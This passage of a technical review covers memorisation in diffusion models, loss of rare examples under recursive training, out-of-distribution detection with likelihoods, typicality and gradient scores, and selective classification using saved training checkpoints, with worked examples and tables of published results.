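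Many of the highly memorised images were not outliers. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, van den Burg and Williams examined the 5% of 162,770 training images with the highest memorisation scores. In the groups of images with the lowest likelihoods, about four in five were highly memorised. But more than half of the highly memorised images had likelihoods within the central 90% of the whole set. The finished model assigns such an image an ordinary likelihood because it trained on it, so the memorisation can be detected by retraining without the image but not from that likelihood.

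### A usable loss for one image

Diffusion models do not give the likelihood of an image directly, so researchers mostly work with the denoising loss. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, define memorisation as the expected difference in log-likelihood with and without the image, much as van den Burg and Williams do. They link it to the loss through a known identity:

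$$-\log p_\phi(x)=\ell(\phi,x)+C+\text{Gap}_\phi(x)$$

Here φ is the model's parameters, C is a constant, and the gap depends on how consistent the model's denoising is across noise levels. The identity holds only for a particular weighting of the noise levels in the loss. The difference in loss between two models is therefore the negative of their difference in log-likelihood only if their gaps are the same.

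The denoising loss on one image varies with the noise pattern and noise level drawn each time. The level matters because the network can easily identify the noise in a picture that is almost entirely noise, whatever the picture was. When the noise is faint, the network has to separate it from fine detail, and having memorised the picture helps much more.

The number of draws to average depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the loss on one image has a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, and training on the image lowers its mean loss by 0.02. A single draw is too noisy to show that difference, but averaging 1,600 draws reduces the standard error to 0.005. Using the same draws at every checkpoint should make the comparison more precise.

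Cumulative loss, one of the log-based scores for classifiers, might still work on a diffusion model's training log, because summing over hundreds of epochs also averages over the random draws. LT-IQR, another of these scores, would probably work less well, because much of the spread it measures would come from those draws.

Group averages need far fewer noise draws. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, fixed the noise at a low level (standard deviation about 0.14) and averaged over the whole training set and 2,048 test images. With just five noise draws, the error bars were too small to see.

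Sule and colleagues instead followed individual images. They trained diffusion models on 128 and 1,024 ImageNet pictures, then trained new models without the ten most memorised pictures from each set. The original models' loss on those pictures soon fell well below the new models' loss. The difference then stayed fairly stable until the share of copies among generated images approached 100%, when it grew quickly again. The comparison covers a whole training run, but only for the pictures that the models memorised most, so it cannot show whether loss changes differently for rare and ordinary pictures during training.

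### When copying begins

To measure copying, Bonnaire and colleagues generated 10,000 images at each stage of training. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A generated face at distance 2 from one training photograph and 9 from the next would count as a copy. The test does not work when the training set contains exact duplicates of an image, because a copy of that image is equally close to both.

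In one study, a network with 4 million parameters was trained on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network began copying training images after roughly 300 steps per image in the set, which would be about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. In networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, doubling the width of the layers roughly halved the number of steps to both peak quality and the start of copying.

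Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later for larger datasets, in proportion to their size, even when every training step used the whole dataset. All images then had the same number of exposures at any given step, which rules out the possibility that the delay occurs only because each image comes up less often in a larger dataset, as it does with a fixed batch size. Their explanation is that a model can copy only after learning a very irregular function, which pulls each noisy picture towards one particular training image. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the smooth part of the solution hardly depends on the individual images.

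At the low noise level, test loss began to rise while training loss kept falling, some time before copying appeared in the generated pictures. This early warning may depend on how researchers measure the loss. In Sule and colleagues' experiments on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures, validation loss fell throughout training, even though all but the largest dataset led to 100% copying. This is possibly because they averaged the loss over noise levels, which could hide a rise at low noise, but the two studies also used different data.

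Sule and colleagues propose tracking the curvature of the loss around each image. On CelebA, the average curvature for validation images diverged from that for training images when copying of training images began to accelerate. On ImageNet, the relative difference peaked only when most of the models were already copying heavily. The curvature for a single image did not predict how often the model would copy it, so this signal can help developers decide when to stop training but not which images to protect.

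### Duplicates or outliers first?

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites earlier work that linked copying to both duplicates and out-of-distribution images. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues tested whether models reproduce rare or common examples first when the training data has no duplicates. They trained diffusion models with 25 and 409 million parameters on 20,000 unique strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were much more common than others, and recorded when each training string first appeared among 100,000 generated ones. On average, strings built from common pieces appeared earlier, except when only the grammar's top-level rules had uneven frequencies.

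A model with 109 million parameters, trained on 10,000 CelebA photographs, also reproduced faces with common combinations of features earlier than faces with rare ones. The researchers estimated how common each combination was from the 40 labels that come with the photographs, such as "bald".

These results depend on the model generating a copy, but a model may store a picture that it hardly ever generates. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) developed a test that does not rely on sampling. They give a picture to the denoiser at a fixed noise level σ, feed the output back in, and repeat this up to 50 times. If the result stays close to the original, the model has retained the picture at that level. The critical scale σ_c is the highest noise level at which the model retains the picture.

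For a perfect denoiser and a picture with a single neighbour at distance d, they show that

$$\sigma_c\approx\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}$$

where θ is the small share of the training data that consists of copies of the picture. At one copy in 10,000, σ_c is about 0.23d. A second copy raises it by only 4%, while doubling the distance doubles it. An isolated picture can therefore have a high critical scale without any duplicates.

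Trained networks only approximate this. López Amado and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters on CIFAR-10, with 64 of its images repeated 2 to 800 times. Those images made up a fifth to a quarter of the training set but a third of the generated pictures. The median σ_c was 0.137 for images the model had never trained on, 0.142 for training images without duplicates, and at least 1.04 for images with eight or more copies. The small difference between the first two groups might be expected from the length of the run. Its 500,000 steps came to about ten per distinct image, far below the 300 at which Bonnaire and colleagues' smaller network began to copy. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) also found that a model can memorise duplicated CIFAR-10 images while generating new pictures from the rest.

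A second experiment added increasingly unusual pictures to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1 to 32 copies of each added picture. López Amado and colleagues generated 100,000 images from each model. They flagged an added picture if its σ_c exceeded that of 95% of similar pictures the model had not trained on, which set the false-positive rate at 5%.

| Added pictures | Copies needed to appear in the output | Copies needed for σ_c to flag them | Share flagged among those never generated |
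|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | About 8 | 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar classes | About 8 | 8 | 22.0% |
| Photographed house numbers | About 8 | 4 | 48.6% |
| Coloured handwritten digits | About 8 | 1 | 88.2% |

The answer therefore depends on what "memorised" means. Models generate copies of duplicated and typical pictures first, but they can store a very unusual picture from a single copy in the training data without generating it. A developer who searches only the outputs would miss pictures stored this way. The critical scale finds them, but its threshold came from other pictures of the same kind, which a developer looking for an unknown anomaly would not have.

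The test also works on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a larger, public text-to-image model whose denoiser has about 860 million parameters. The critical scale separated known copied images from controls with an AUROC of 0.917, and a version that compares results with and without the caption reached 0.997. An existing method, which compares the model's noise predictions with and without the caption, had already reached 0.999.

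### Rare features that disappear before copying

Between learning to generate good pictures and copying its training pictures, a model can go through a phase in which its outputs become more typical than its training data. In the artificial grammar, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared how often each rule appeared in the training and generated strings. The frequencies first moved closer together, then moved apart as copying began, with the most common rule appearing too often and the rarer ones too seldom. On CelebA, the generated faces also shifted towards common features after image quality had levelled off and before copying became widespread. This phase lasted longer in a model with 63 million parameters than in the one with 109 million.

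They suspect that the network stores common training examples in capacity that had supported rare rules. The evidence is indirect. The share of valid strings dipped at the same time, and the dip was smaller in larger models, which have capacity to spare.

This shift is a change in how often features appear, and no single output reveals it because a face with common features is still a good output. Detecting it requires thousands of images per checkpoint and a way to recognise the features. Test loss can help, since in the grammar it usually began to rise before the frequencies moved apart. But the two changes could come close together, so a developer who saves checkpoints too far apart might pick one from the wrong phase.

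### Retraining on generated images

Rare pictures can also disappear over several generations of models if each model trains partly on the previous one's output. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories. Their reference data was 80% T-shirts and 20% bags. The first generator trained on 128 real pictures. In one experiment, each of the six later generators trained on 72 new real pictures and 56 generated by its predecessor.

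A fixed classifier labelled every generated picture. The researchers defined the most typical bags as those for which the classifier's confidence in the label "bag" was at least the median for real bags. These made up about 10% of the reference data. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to about 5.7% of the output, which is 57.4% of their reference share.

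This result comes from a version of the experiment in which the researchers added noise to the generated pictures before retraining. The noise changed the eight numbers from which the generator builds each picture. Without the noise, typical bags kept 81.9% of their share, so more than half of the loss came from the noise.

Counting pictures by category does not reveal the loss of typical bags. The noise turned some T-shirts into pictures that the classifier labelled as bags, and it made typical bags less typical, though most of them probably still counted as bags. Averaged over the six rounds, the noise raised the number of pictures labelled as bags from 218 to 240 in every 1,000 generated, while the number of typical bags fell from 65 to 28. A developer who watched only the first number would conclude that the rare category was growing. The noise also increased the distance between the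 image features of generated and real pictures from 12.3 to 20.5. A developer could tell from this increase that something was wrong, but not that the problem concerned bags.

Losses also occurred without added noise when bags were rarer. In 15 of 16 settings where bags made up 1.25 to 12.5% of the reference data, the share of typical bags had a more than 20% chance of falling by over half within six rounds. Small samples explain part of this. If 1.25% of pictures are bags, a random sample of 128 pictures has a 20% chance of containing no bags and a 45% chance of containing no typical ones.

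Zhang, Du and Luhan could predict such losses without running all six rounds in every setting. They measured how a generator's output after one round depended on the number of bags in its training set, then calculated the effect of repeating that round. For the experiment with 72 real pictures, they predicted that the typical bags' share would fall by more than half in 34.6% of runs with noise and 10.9% without. The observed rates were 35.4% and 8.9%. In separate tests on two-dimensional data, the prediction method failed for one common way of sampling from diffusion models, because the samples kept drifting from round to round.

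The image experiments with added noise covered one pair of categories at a single frequency, and they defined "typical" by a classifier's confidence, which might not match a person's judgement. Even so, they show why checking outputs one at a time is not enough. A developer can detect a copied picture by searching the training set for it, but an odd-looking bag is still plausible on its own. The developer can see that typical bags are missing only by comparing many outputs with a reference set, at a finer level than the category.

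## Likelihood and gradients of the finished model

A new input has no training log, but anyone who has the finished model can compute the probability the model assigns to it. The simplest detector, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, flags every input with a low probability. Image generators, however, often assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to their training data. This is surprising because training raises the probability of the training data and the total is fixed, which should leave less for unfamiliar inputs.

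### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that turns an image into simple random numbers through reversible steps, so the image's exact likelihood can be calculated. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean more likely images.

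| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images, same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model therefore assigns an image of a house number a likelihood about 2^3,300 times that of an unseen CIFAR-10 image.

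VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time much as a language model predicts tokens, behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have avoided it. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) later found the problem in diffusion models too, in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*.

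Flagging high likelihoods instead doesn't work either, because the effect disappears when the two datasets are swapped. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.088 for detecting house numbers with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.983 for detecting CIFAR-10 images with one trained on house numbers. Reversing the detector would change these to 0.912 and 0.017.

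### Simple images, local texture and the prior

One explanation is that house numbers are simpler pictures. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of images from any source Q into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p_\theta)-H(Q)$$

The divergence D_KL measures how far the model's distribution is from Q, and the entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the images from Q are. If a model fits its own data perfectly and those data have an entropy of 100, their average log-likelihood is −100. Images from a simpler source with an entropy of 60 and a divergence of 30 average −90, so they get a higher log-likelihood even though the model fits them worse. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of real image collections, which is hard to do.

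Nalisnick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. Reducing an image's contrast should therefore raise its likelihood, and it did. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

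Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute this problem to the networks learning local details, such as how closely a pixel matches its neighbours. These details determine most of an image's likelihood and are much the same in all natural photographs. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a general collection ranked images by likelihood almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. In another test, the researchers combined two images so that the result looked like the first but had the second's mix of coarse and fine detail. The combined image's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the second image and was almost unrelated to that of the first.

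A network without this preference for local detail can detect anomalies better even though it fits the training data less well. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small patches, with fully connected ones, the fit to Fashion-MNIST worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point to the prior, the simple distribution that the network reshapes into images, as a cause of high likelihoods on out-of-distribution inputs. The prior is usually a single Gaussian, whereas real data form separate clusters. A network that stretches one Gaussian over two clusters leaves a region of fairly high density between them. In a two-dimensional test, points in this region had an average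 log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of real data. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the average for points between the clusters fell to −40.11. A two-Gaussian prior also made MNIST digits much less likely under models trained on trousers and trainers from Fashion-MNIST. But single-Gaussian models trained on just one of these categories still gave the digits a high likelihood, so the mismatch between the prior and the clusters cannot be the whole cause.

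The failure can occur without a deep network or an unsuitable prior. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.02 for house numbers. This favours simplicity as the general explanation, though convolutional networks and single-cloud priors may make the failure worse. But simplicity may not be the full explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if the two kinds of image do not overlap at all, a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero, however simple they are. In that case, the models must also fit their data imperfectly.

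### The typical set

Part of the puzzle is that the most likely point of a distribution can be one that it almost never produces. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the log-density at a point x is

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}$$

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where the second term is zero. In 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate of a random sample adds 1 to ‖x‖² on average, so ‖x‖² is about 1,000. The log-density at the origin is therefore about 500 nats above that of a usual sample, a nat being the unit of natural logarithms. That is a factor of about 10²¹⁷.

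Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. Nearly all lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 31.6 (the square root of 1,000), with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The chance of a sample falling within half that distance is less than 1 in 10¹³⁸, because halving the distance shrinks the enclosed volume by a factor of about 10³⁰¹ but raises the density by a factor of only about 10¹⁶³.

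The typical set consists of the points whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy. In this example, the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, which puts the origin far outside the typical set. A detector that flags low densities would rate the origin as the most normal point.

The same thing happens with discrete data such as text. *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows*, a blog post accompanying the work by Dauncey and colleagues, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 10,000 tosses is all heads, but about 99.99% of the time a sequence contains between 5,800 and 6,200 heads.

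### Flagging likelihoods that are too high or too low

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test. It flags a batch of M inputs if their average negative log-likelihood is too far from the entropy H in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(x_m)-H\right|>\epsilon$$

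They estimated H from the training images and set the threshold ε using images held out from training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. With a model trained on ImageNet, it flagged 2% of two-image CIFAR-10 batches, 20% of ten-image batches and 74% of 25-image batches.

Batches help because averaging reduces random variation. If all ten images in a batch are anomalous and their likelihoods are shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the batch average is shifted by 4.7 standard errors. Batching helps little when anomalies arrive singly. With one anomaly among nine normal images, the shift is only about 0.5 standard errors, which the test would almost always miss.

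On single images, Wang and colleagues found that a two-sided test raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 in a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10. The test lowered the AUROC for CelebA faces from 0.88 to 0.77, because unusually low likelihoods already distinguished the faces well.

Two different kinds of image can also have the same range of likelihoods, in which case no threshold will separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing also failed to separate them from images of letters, flagging only 1% of letter batches even with 25 images in each. A further problem with testing a model's outputs is that they usually fall inside its typical set.

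### Comparing a specific model with a general one

If simple images get a high likelihood from every model, comparing two models should cancel the effect. The score is

$$\log p_{\text{specific}}(x)-\log p_{\text{general}}(x)$$

where the specific model has trained on normal data and the general one on a wider range. Suppose the specific model encodes a frog photograph in 10,600 bits and a house number in 7,300, while the general model needs 10,800 and 7,100. The frog scores +200 and the house number −200, even though both models find the house number far more likely. In the formula by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, the entropy appears in both averages and drops out.

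Researchers have built the general model in several ways. Ren and colleagues trained it on corrupted copies of the normal data, and Serrà and colleagues used the size of the image file after PNG compression. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection. The table gives their AUROCs when the specific model was Glow. LSUN is a collection of photographed scenes.

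| Normal images | Unusual images | Likelihood alone | Ratio to PNG | Ratio to general Glow | Ratio to general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio works best when the two models have the same design. Otherwise it partly measures which design suits the image better. This probably explains the poor results in the last column. PNG made detection worse in the one case where likelihood alone already worked well. Among the unusual images, those from CIFAR-100 were the hardest to detect, and they resemble CIFAR-10 images in style and differ mainly in their subjects.

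*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. Adjusting for the compressed size of the image raised the AUROC for MNIST digits from 0.165 to 0.932, but lowered it for pure noise from 1.000 to 0.490, no better than guessing. Testing only on MNIST, the well-known failure case, would not have revealed this drop.

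The choice of general model also matters. On brain scans, with one type of scan treated as normal and three as unusual, Schirrmeister and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.533 from likelihood alone, 0.683 from the ratio to the web-image model and 0.783 from the ratio to a model of all four types. They also trained the CIFAR-10 model to give web images a low likelihood, which raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.668 to 0.845. Both improvements came from giving the detector more information about unusual images.

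High scores on these tests may not mean that a detector recognises unusual content. Wang and colleagues predicted each pixel value from earlier ones and checked whether the errors were correlated, since errors on normal images should be uncorrelated. This method gave an AUROC of 0.95 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, even with a linear model in place of a neural network. If a detector can do well on the standard test using only linear correlations between pixels, a good result is little evidence of whether it could find a strange picture with ordinary textures.

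### What one more training step would do

Gradient scores use a different property of the finished model. They measure how strongly an input would change the parameters if the model trained on it. With ℓ(x) as the negative log-likelihood, the score is

$$S(x)=\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x),\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla\ell(y)\,\nabla\ell(y)^{\top}\right]$$

The Fisher information matrix F measures how large the gradients usually are on the model's own samples and how they vary together. Dividing by F gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are usually small.

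Suppose a model has two parameters, with usual squared gradients of 9 and 0.01 and no correlation between them. An ordinary input with gradient (3, 0.1) scores 9/9 + 0.01/0.01 = 2. An unusual one with gradient (3, 0.2) scores 9/9 + 0.04/0.01 = 5. The squared lengths of the two gradients, 9.01 and 9.04, are almost the same.

If an optimiser takes one step on x, moving the parameters by −αF⁻¹∇ℓ(x), the loss on x changes by about −αS(x). The finished model can therefore be used to estimate a hypothetical drop in loss for an input it never trained on, for which the real drop after exposure is undefined. S(x) also measures the size of the step by how much it would change the model's distribution. Unlike GraNd, S(x) needs no label. Scores that use several checkpoints add information from steps actually taken during training.

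The gradient also avoids a weakness of image likelihoods, which are densities and so depend on how colour is encoded. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. Each image's likelihood score changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, while the gap in scores between house-number images and CIFAR-10 is about 1.1. The term that the conversion adds to each log-likelihood does not depend on the model's parameters, so the conversion leaves the gradient unchanged.

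Computing the exact score is infeasible for most networks. Dauncey and colleagues' Glow model had about 44 million parameters, and its Fisher matrix would take up about 7,700 terabytes. Instead, they computed the squared gradient length separately for each of the model's 1,353 layers, recorded the usual range of each on held-out images, and flagged inputs whose lengths were jointly improbable. The method can flag inputs with unusually short gradients as well as unusually long ones. By the usual operation counts, it takes about three times as much computation as the likelihood alone because it needs a backward pass.

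For single images, the gradient score beat the typicality test on 17 of 20 pairs of image collections with Glow. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested against | Typicality, 1 image | Gradient, 1 image | Typicality, 5 images | Gradient, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.997 |
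| Traffic signs | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.612 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.415 | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.671 |

The large gain from five images on some pairs may come from adding their gradients before measuring the length. As in the edge-of-stability experiments, gradients that point the same way have a longer sum than scattered ones. This makes unusual images with something in common easier to detect as a group, but it does not help detect a lone anomaly.

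Neither method was consistently better with diffusion models, though the gradient score had the higher average. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on single house numbers, the gradient method scored only 0.557, against 0.901 for the typicality test. Dauncey and colleagues used just one denoising step because the full likelihood estimate took about a minute per image. They suspect that Glow did better because it has more layers, which supply more gradient measurements. Both methods also did poorly on a VAE that generated poor images, so detection seems to depend on how well the model has learned its data.

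These figures date from 2024 and come from 32-by-32-pixel images, so they are weak evidence about the large text and image generators that companies deployed in 2026.

### Anomalous compared with what?

Some critics think that better scores cannot solve the problem because the problem itself is badly defined. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density depends on how the data are represented, so using it to find anomalies rests on strong unstated assumptions. A suitable change of representation can change which points have the highest density. Flagging low densities is equivalent to using a likelihood ratio whose general model spreads its probability evenly over all possible pixel values, and what counts as "evenly" depends on the colour system.

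Dauncey and colleagues cite a related result from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) that no test on single inputs can work against every possible alternative. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of normal images. A source that produced only images from the other 95% would never be flagged, although its distribution differs from that of normal images. A less contrived example is a source that produces images of a single CIFAR-10 class, such as frogs. Its distribution also differs from that of the full dataset, but there is no reason for a model trained on the full dataset to reject any of its images.

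If a developer can specify the alternative, the likelihood ratio between the normal data and that alternative is the most powerful test. The task is then close to ordinary classification, which does not help detect anomalies that nobody foresaw. The dispute has continued, as the title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) suggests.

The post *Per-Sample Gradients* proposes looking for novelty, which it defines as structure that the model has not learned but could learn. A driver learns nothing from an oddly shaped cloud, even though it is improbable, but does learn from seeing a skateboarder for the first time. Gradients suit this definition because they show whether an update would improve the model's predictions. In the coin example, 60 heads followed by 40 tails has an ordinary likelihood, but a model able to learn about order could predict the sequence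 better.

This reasonably answers the complaint about representation but only partly answers the one about alternatives. A model built to treat every toss as independent cannot detect the block of heads, so the network's design now determines which anomalies count. A single training step can also lower the loss on a text by starting to memorise it, even if nothing in it would help with other texts. The post accepts that out-of-distribution detection is not well defined until someone specifies what to detect, and suggests that different layers may respond to different kinds of anomaly.

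## Running new inputs through saved checkpoints

A developer who has kept a model's checkpoints can run a new input through each of them to see when in training the prediction settled. Likelihood and Fisher scores, by contrast, need only the finished model. A new input has no recorded answer, so developers usually compare each checkpoint's prediction with the finished model's.

*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison for selective classification, in which a classifier declines to answer when its prediction is probably wrong. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 8 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and an error rate of 1%.

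### Disagreement with the final prediction

Let f₁, …, f_T be the checkpoints, with f_T the finished model. For each checkpoint, the disagreement indicator for an input x is

$$a_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f_t(x)=f_T(x)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If five checkpoints label a photograph "deer, horse, deer, deer, deer", the indicators are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Computing these indicators doesn't require the true label, unlike counting forgetting events.

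Rabanser and colleagues assume that correct predictions on new inputs settle in the same way as predictions on training examples. Let e_t be the share of training examples whose label at checkpoint t differs from their final one, and v_t the variance of the indicator across those examples. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then gives

$$\Pr[\text{a training example has indicators } a_1,\dots,a_T]\;\le\;\min_t\frac{v_t}{(a_t-e_t)^2}$$

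If 2% of training examples still disagree at a late checkpoint, then e_t is 0.02 and v_t is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. For an input that disagrees there, the bound is 0.0196/0.98², or about 2%. For an input that agrees, the bound is 0.0196/0.02² = 49, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1.

Rabanser and colleagues present this as a bound on the probability that x belongs to the training set, but their proof bounds how often training examples behave like x. These two quantities can differ widely. For example, if 2% of training examples and 0.1% of other inputs changed their label that late, a late change would make it more likely that x was a training example. The inequality is better read as motivation for a score than as a guarantee.

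To get a score, they treat e_t as zero. The bound then equals the smallest v_t among the checkpoints that disagree, and since v_t falls during training, it depends only on the last disagreement. The classifier declines to answer if its prediction changed too late. One unlucky batch near the end of training can decide the result, so they also tried a weighted average:

$$s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_t v_t\,a_t}{\sum_t a_t},\qquad v_t=1-\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k$$

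A low average means that the disagreements came late. It worked best with k = 0.05, and better than the last disagreement alone. A later version of the method, in Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, uses a weighted sum, for which a high value is suspicious:

$$g(x)=\sum_t\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k a_t$$

The table compares the scores for four invented inputs and ten checkpoints, with k = 0.05 for the average and k = 2 for the sum.

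| Input | Checkpoints that disagree | Last disagreement | Average (low is suspicious) | Sum (high is suspicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | None | None | Accepted | 0 |
| Settles early | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.093 | 0.05 |
| Changes once, late | 9 | 9 | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Wavers | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 9 | 0.032 | 2.39 |

Only the sum clearly ranks the constantly wavering input last. The last disagreement does not separate the bottom two inputs, and the average ranks the input with a single late change as more suspicious than the wavering one, because the wavering input's early disagreements raise its average.

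### Coverage on CIFAR-10

Rabanser and colleagues tested the average on VGG16, an image classifier with about 15 million parameters in the version usually trained on small images. The table shows percentage coverage on CIFAR-10 at three target error rates. "Final confidence" is the finished model's highest class probability.

| Target error | Checkpoints | Self-Adaptive Training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Final confidence |
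|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91.2 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |
| 1% | 86.4 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 79.1 |
| 0.5% | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 71.2 |

The checkpoint score clearly beats the final model's confidence but only matches Self-Adaptive Training, which adds an "abstain" class and feeds a running average of the model's past predictions back into the loss. Self-Adaptive Training also uses training dynamics, but a developer has to choose it before training starts, while the checkpoint score works on any classifier with saved checkpoints.

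The same figures show how well the score detects errors. The classifier got about 607 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Reducing the error rate on the remaining images to 1% meant rejecting 1,360 images with the checkpoint score. About 520 of those were errors, giving a recall of 86%, a precision of 38% and a false-positive rate of 9%. Reaching the same error rate with final confidence meant rejecting 2,090 images, with a precision of 25% and a false-positive rate of 17%.

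The 86.4% does not carry over to other networks. Rabanser repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) and reported accuracy at fixed levels of coverage. Interpolating between those levels gives 1% error at a coverage of about 72% for the weighted sum and 70% for Self-Adaptive Training. Final confidence never reaches 1% error, because even the most confident predictions are wrong at least 1.3% of the time.

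The advantage also depends on coverage, the share of inputs the classifier has to answer. At 90% coverage, using checkpoints instead of final confidence cut the error by 0.95 percentage points in the 2022 experiment but by 0.1 points in the later one. In the later experiment, accuracy on the 10% of images with the best scores was 100.0% using checkpoints and 98.7% using final confidence. Checkpoints therefore seem most useful for catching predictions that are confident and wrong.

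### Numbers and forecasts

The later version also covers models that predict numbers, replacing the indicator with a distance, a_t = ‖f_t(x) − f_T(x)‖. If the finished model predicts a price of $310,000 for a house and two earlier checkpoints predicted $290,000 and $305,000, the disagreements are $20,000 and $5,000. For a forecast of several future values, the score sums the distances over all of them.

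Rabanser tested this on house prices, concrete strength and fish toxicity, using networks of only about 200 parameters, and on two collections of time series with DeepAR, a recurrent forecasting network. The checkpoint score did about as well as an ensemble of separately trained models, and better when the model answered only a small share of the inputs. None of the experiments used a text or image generator. DeepAR comes closest to a language model because it produces one value after another, but the distance between outputs has a fixed meaning only for forecasts, since two texts can differ in every word and both be good answers.

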